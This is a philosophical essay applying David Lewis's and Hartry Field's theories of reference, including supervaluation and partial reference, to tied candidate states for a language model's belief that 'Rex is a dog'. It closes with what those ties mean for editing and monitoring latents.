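The network has two copies of the information that Rex is a dog, along u₁ and u₂. If either copy is enough for the dog-food advice, nothing about the network favours one of them as the belief. The remaining question is about words. The phrase "the belief that Rex is a dog" might refer to one copy, to both or to nothing, and it may or may not still be true that the model believes that Rex is a dog.

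### Lewis's rules for ties

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis says that if a theory fits exactly one set of things, its terms name the members of that set. If it fits no set, its terms name nothing, which is why we say there is no such thing as phlogiston. For theories that fit several sets, Rudolf Carnap had proposed that the terms name the members of one of those sets. Lewis objected that only an arbitrary choice could determine which one, and he concluded that in this case too the terms name nothing and the theory counts as false.

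Lewis could be strict because he thought scientists could reasonably hope to avoid ties. He conceded that we couldn't dismiss theories for having ties if ties were inevitable. One of his examples is a theory that describes a machine's states only by how inputs move it from one state to another and what outputs it produces. He expected a complete account of the machine's internal structure to rule out a second set of states that followed the same rules, but the network with two copies allows one.

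He also proposed a test. If people learned that a theory fitted several sets of things, calling it false would confirm his rule and calling it true would confirm Carnap's. Probably few people who heard that a model stores a fact twice would conclude that the model doesn't believe it.

The rule looks worse when several terms depend on one another. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis supposes that the detective's story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and also of Green, Peacock and Scarlet. Peacock is Y in both cases, but Lewis was still inclined to say that none of the three names refers to anyone. By the same reasoning, a tie between u₁ and u₂ would leave "desire" without a reference, even if only one state fits the desire role. Lewis also treats belief as one relation between a subject and many propositions, so the tie is between two relations that differ only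 over Rex. If "belief" names neither relation, the model has no beliefs about anything, because it has two copies of one fact.

Real candidates rarely fit a role perfectly. In his 1970 paper, Lewis suggests replacing the theory with a slightly weaker one that near-occupants satisfy. In his 1972 paper, he gives the name to whatever comes nearest to fitting, provided that it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 but the right time was 11:37, "Y" still names the person who went.

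In the Rex example, the "dog" latent satisfies all three clauses of the toy theory, and the "labrador" latent satisfies only clauses 2 and 3. If the name goes to the nearest fit, it goes to "dog". A weaker theory that requires any two clauses creates a tie, because both latents fit it. Neither approach helps choose between u₁ and u₂, which fit equally well.

In 1972, Lewis compared the name of a role with two occupants to "the moon of Mars", which he thought named nothing because Mars has two moons. He softened this view in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), writing that it "might be better, sometimes or always" to call such a name ambiguous in reference. He leaned towards saying that "the moon of Mars" is ambiguous too.

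In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) held that when several candidates fit a name equally well, the result depends on how alike they are. If they are different enough, the name refers to nothing. If they are similar enough, it is indeterminate which of them it names. In intermediate cases, it is indeterminate which of these two verdicts applies.

He doesn't say in what respect the candidates have to be alike, and this matters for Rex. The directions of the "dog" latent and the probe built from texts about fifty breeds are only about 4 degrees apart, so any indeterminacy between them is slight. The two copies are at right angles, so they have nothing in common as directions, but they respond to the same texts and contribute to the same advice. A functionalist should presumably compare causes and effects, and by that standard the copies are alike.

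Lewis arrived at this rule while discussing a much worse tie. A theory might say only that red is the surface property that typically causes experiences of red, and that an experience of red is the state that red things typically cause. Green and experiences of green fit the same description equally well. Lewis would break the tie by adding to the theory, for instance by giving examples of red things. The remaining ties are over exactly where one colour ends and the next begins, and he remarks that "it is perfect determinacy that would be hard to believe".

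Adding platitudes to the theory of belief should also reduce ties. But Lewis wants the additions to be common knowledge among everyone who speaks the language, which rules out platitudes about, say, the stripe on one football team's jumper. Far fewer people know anything about activation vectors, so platitudes about them would be ruled out too. Researchers can use a measurement to break ties in their own work, but that won't determine what everyone else means by "belief".

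Papineau (1996) argues that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this normally doesn't matter because their reference is still determinate. He allows exceptions, and belief may be one. The "dog" latent and the three breed latents taken together fit equally well unless common-sense psychology requires that a person can lose one belief and keep the others, which would favour the "dog" latent. It is unclear whether common-sense psychology requires this.

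### Partial reference

Lewis credits his change of mind to Hartry Field, who wrote *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (Field, 1973). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Field's view as less sweeping than Quine's, because it concerns only some cases.

Field's main example is Newton's word "mass". Physicists now distinguish two quantities: proper mass, which doesn't depend on a body's speed, and relativistic mass, which increases with it. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass stays the same however fast it moves, which is true only of proper mass. Neither quantity is clearly the one he meant, so Field says that Newton's word *partially denoted* both. A sentence containing it is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and neither true nor false otherwise.

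Latents can divide the requirements of a role in the same way. A "dog" latent with absorption doesn't fire on labradors, but removing it from a poodle's vector leaves the information about breed intact. The three breed latents together cover every dog, but that information is lost when their contribution is removed. Someone who thinks these faults are equally serious could say that "the belief that this animal is a dog" partially denotes both the "dog" latent and the group of breed latents.

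This rule gives a sensible result for a poodle. Both candidates are active, so the model counts as believing that the animal is a dog. The rule also avoids the collapse that follows from Lewis's first rule, because a word that partially denotes two things can still appear in true sentences. But it doesn't settle whether the model believes that a labrador is a dog, because only one candidate is active.

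### True on every choice

Field's rule is closely related to *supervaluation*, a method from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Lewis describes how Katherine Bedard uses it for theoretical terms. If there is no fact about which of several candidates a name refers to, we consider every admissible way of choosing one. A sentence is true if it is true on every choice, false if it is false on every choice, and otherwise neither.

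For Rex, suppose that the "dog" latent from the small dictionary, which fires on every dog, and the trio of breed latents are the only admissible candidates:

| Sentence | If the belief is the "dog" latent | If the belief is the trio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes that Rex is a dog | true | true | true |
| Exactly one candidate is that belief | true | true | true |
| That belief is a single latent | true | false | neither |
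| Removing that belief leaves the breed intact | true | false | neither |

According to the table, exactly one candidate is the belief, but neither is definitely the belief. Ordinary objects raise the same problem. In *The Problem of the Many* (1980), the philosopher Peter Unger points out that a cloud has no sharp edge. Countless collections of droplets, each differing from the next by only a few, are equally good candidates for being the cloud, so the sky seems to contain either countless clouds or none.

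Lewis gives two replies in *Many, but Almost One* (1993). The first is supervaluation. Whichever collection we choose, exactly one counts as the cloud, so it is true that there is one cloud. The second is that the collections overlap almost completely, so they are almost identical, and in everyday life we count almost identical things as one.

The "dog" latent and the fifty-breed probe are almost identical in this sense, so either reply supports counting one belief. The copies along u₁ and u₂ don't overlap at all. Supervaluation still counts one belief there, but a researcher who counts stored copies will get two. Both counts can be right, because on Lewis's view belief is a relation to propositions, and it is natural to count beliefs by the propositions believed, just as someone who writes an appointment in two diaries still has one appointment.

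### When the candidates disagree

Under supervaluation, "the model believes that Rex is a dog" is true only if it is true on every admissible candidate. Absorption can prevent this by leaving the dictionary's "dog" latent inactive on labradors. If that latent is an admissible candidate, the sentence is false on that choice and true on another. It is then neither true nor false, even though the text called Rex a labrador and the model recommends dog food.

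Excluding the silent latent is reasonable, because it fails clause 1 on labradors, a whole common breed. But most real candidates miss something, and a rule that excluded every candidate with a miss would leave none. Somebody has to decide how many misses are too many, and Lewis expects "semantic indecision about how well is well enough". Where it is unclear whether a candidate is admissible, it will also be unclear whether the model has the belief.

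Small faults also accumulate across candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five admissible candidates. Each fails to fire on 5% of dogs and fires by mistake on 1% of other animals, and their errors are independent. "The model believes that this animal is a dog" then comes out as follows:

| Result | Share of dogs | Share of other animals |
|---|---|---|
| True on every choice | 77% | almost none |
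| Neither true nor false | 23% | 5% |
| False on every choice | almost none | 95% |

Each of these candidates gives the right answer for 95% of dogs, but together they give a definite answer for only 77%. Every additional candidate with errors of its own would lower that figure, so the method works worst when many imperfect candidates are tied.

Researchers may be able to avoid the problem by choosing u, the part that the latents share, as the occupant. The disagreement would then be between two poor measurements of one state, not two equally good occupants. This wouldn't work for candidates with no common part.

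### Naming the candidates together

If choosing one candidate causes trouble, "the belief" could name all of them. In one version, it names a disjunctive state, which the model is in if u₁ or u₂ is active. This gives the right answer about whether the model has the belief, but it seems wrong to say that the disjunction causes the effects that u₁ or u₂ produces, as Lewis's example of the fried meat suggests.

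On another version, the phrase names the copies jointly, as "the twins" names two people. This version suits a network that needs both copies to give the dog-food advice. But if one copy is enough, removing u₁ removes half of the belief even though the model still recommends dog food.

The joint reading doesn't work for overlapping candidates. The "dog" latent contributes u, and the breed latents contribute u + 0.5v. A belief made up of both contributions would contain u twice, but the activation vector contains it only once.

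### Having some occupant or other

A role functionalist identifies the belief with the higher-level property of having some state that fills the belief's role, so it needn't matter which state fills it. Lewis accepts that this property exists but thinks it is a mistake to call it by the mental state's name. He considers the mistake superficial, because people who make it have the right properties in mind and only label them wrongly.

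His own definition, applied to pain, is that a creature has the higher-level property if it is in *the* state that occupies the pain role for creatures of its kind. The word "the" again implies a single occupant, so a role functionalist who wants to allow for ties has to write "a state" instead. With that change, the model believes that Rex is a dog if u₁, u₂ or both are active.

The amended definition also handles absorption differently from supervaluation. With the same five candidates, the model counts as believing that the animal is a dog if at least one of them fires, and at least one fires for almost every dog. At least one also fires for about 5% of other animals, because a false positive from any one candidate is enough. The role functionalist gets a definite answer every time, but needs stricter standards for what counts as an occupant.

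The other problem is that Lewis rejects the higher-level property, like other highly disjunctive states, as a cause. He adds that counting both the property and its occupant as causes would count the same cause twice. He thinks it absurd to deny that mental states such as pain have effects, so he takes "pain" to name the occupant.

*Naming the Colours* offers a less drastic answer to the same difficulty. Surfaces with different microscopic structures can reflect light in the same way, so we may wonder whether the structure or the colour causes what we see. Lewis replies that causes are, strictly speaking, events rather than properties, and that the event of a surface's having a certain structure happens also to be an event of its having a certain colour. The colour experience therefore has one cause, which we can describe either way.

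A role functionalist can use this reply too. The event of u₁ being active in the model is also an event of the model believing that Rex is a dog, so it can be true that the model recommended dog food because it believed this. But a researcher can no longer learn from this explanation which latent was responsible. The further claim that a latent along u₁ caused the advice needs evidence about that latent.

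A researcher who ablated u₁ without knowing about u₂ might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the belief about Rex had no influence on the advice, when u₂ had kept the belief in place.

### Editing and monitoring

Even if there is no fact about which state is the belief, there are facts about what each edit does. They depend on how the tied candidates are related:

| Candidates | Remove one | Remove both |
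|---|---|---|
| u₁ and u₂, either one enough | the advice stays | the advice stops |
| u₁ and u₂, both needed | the advice stops | the advice stops |
| the "dog" latent and the breed latents, which share u | the advice stops | the advice stops, but the edit goes too far |

The overlapping candidates call for the most care. If researchers measure both contributions on Rex's original vector and subtract them, they are left with

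u + 0.5v − u − (u + 0.5v) = −u

The reading along u has fallen to −1 instead of 0, which isn't the same as removing the information that Rex is a dog, and a later layer that responds to negative readings could do something new. To remove a belief, researchers have to subtract both candidates if they are separate copies, but should subtract the shared part only once if they overlap. They therefore need to know how the candidates are related, even if they don't need to decide which one is the belief.

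For monitoring, the choice is instead how many candidates must fire before an alarm sounds. With the five imperfect candidates, requiring only one would catch almost every dog but cause false alarms for about 5% of other animals. Requiring all five would cause almost no false alarms but miss 23% of dogs. The better choice depends on whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm, and no rule about what "belief" refers to can determine that.
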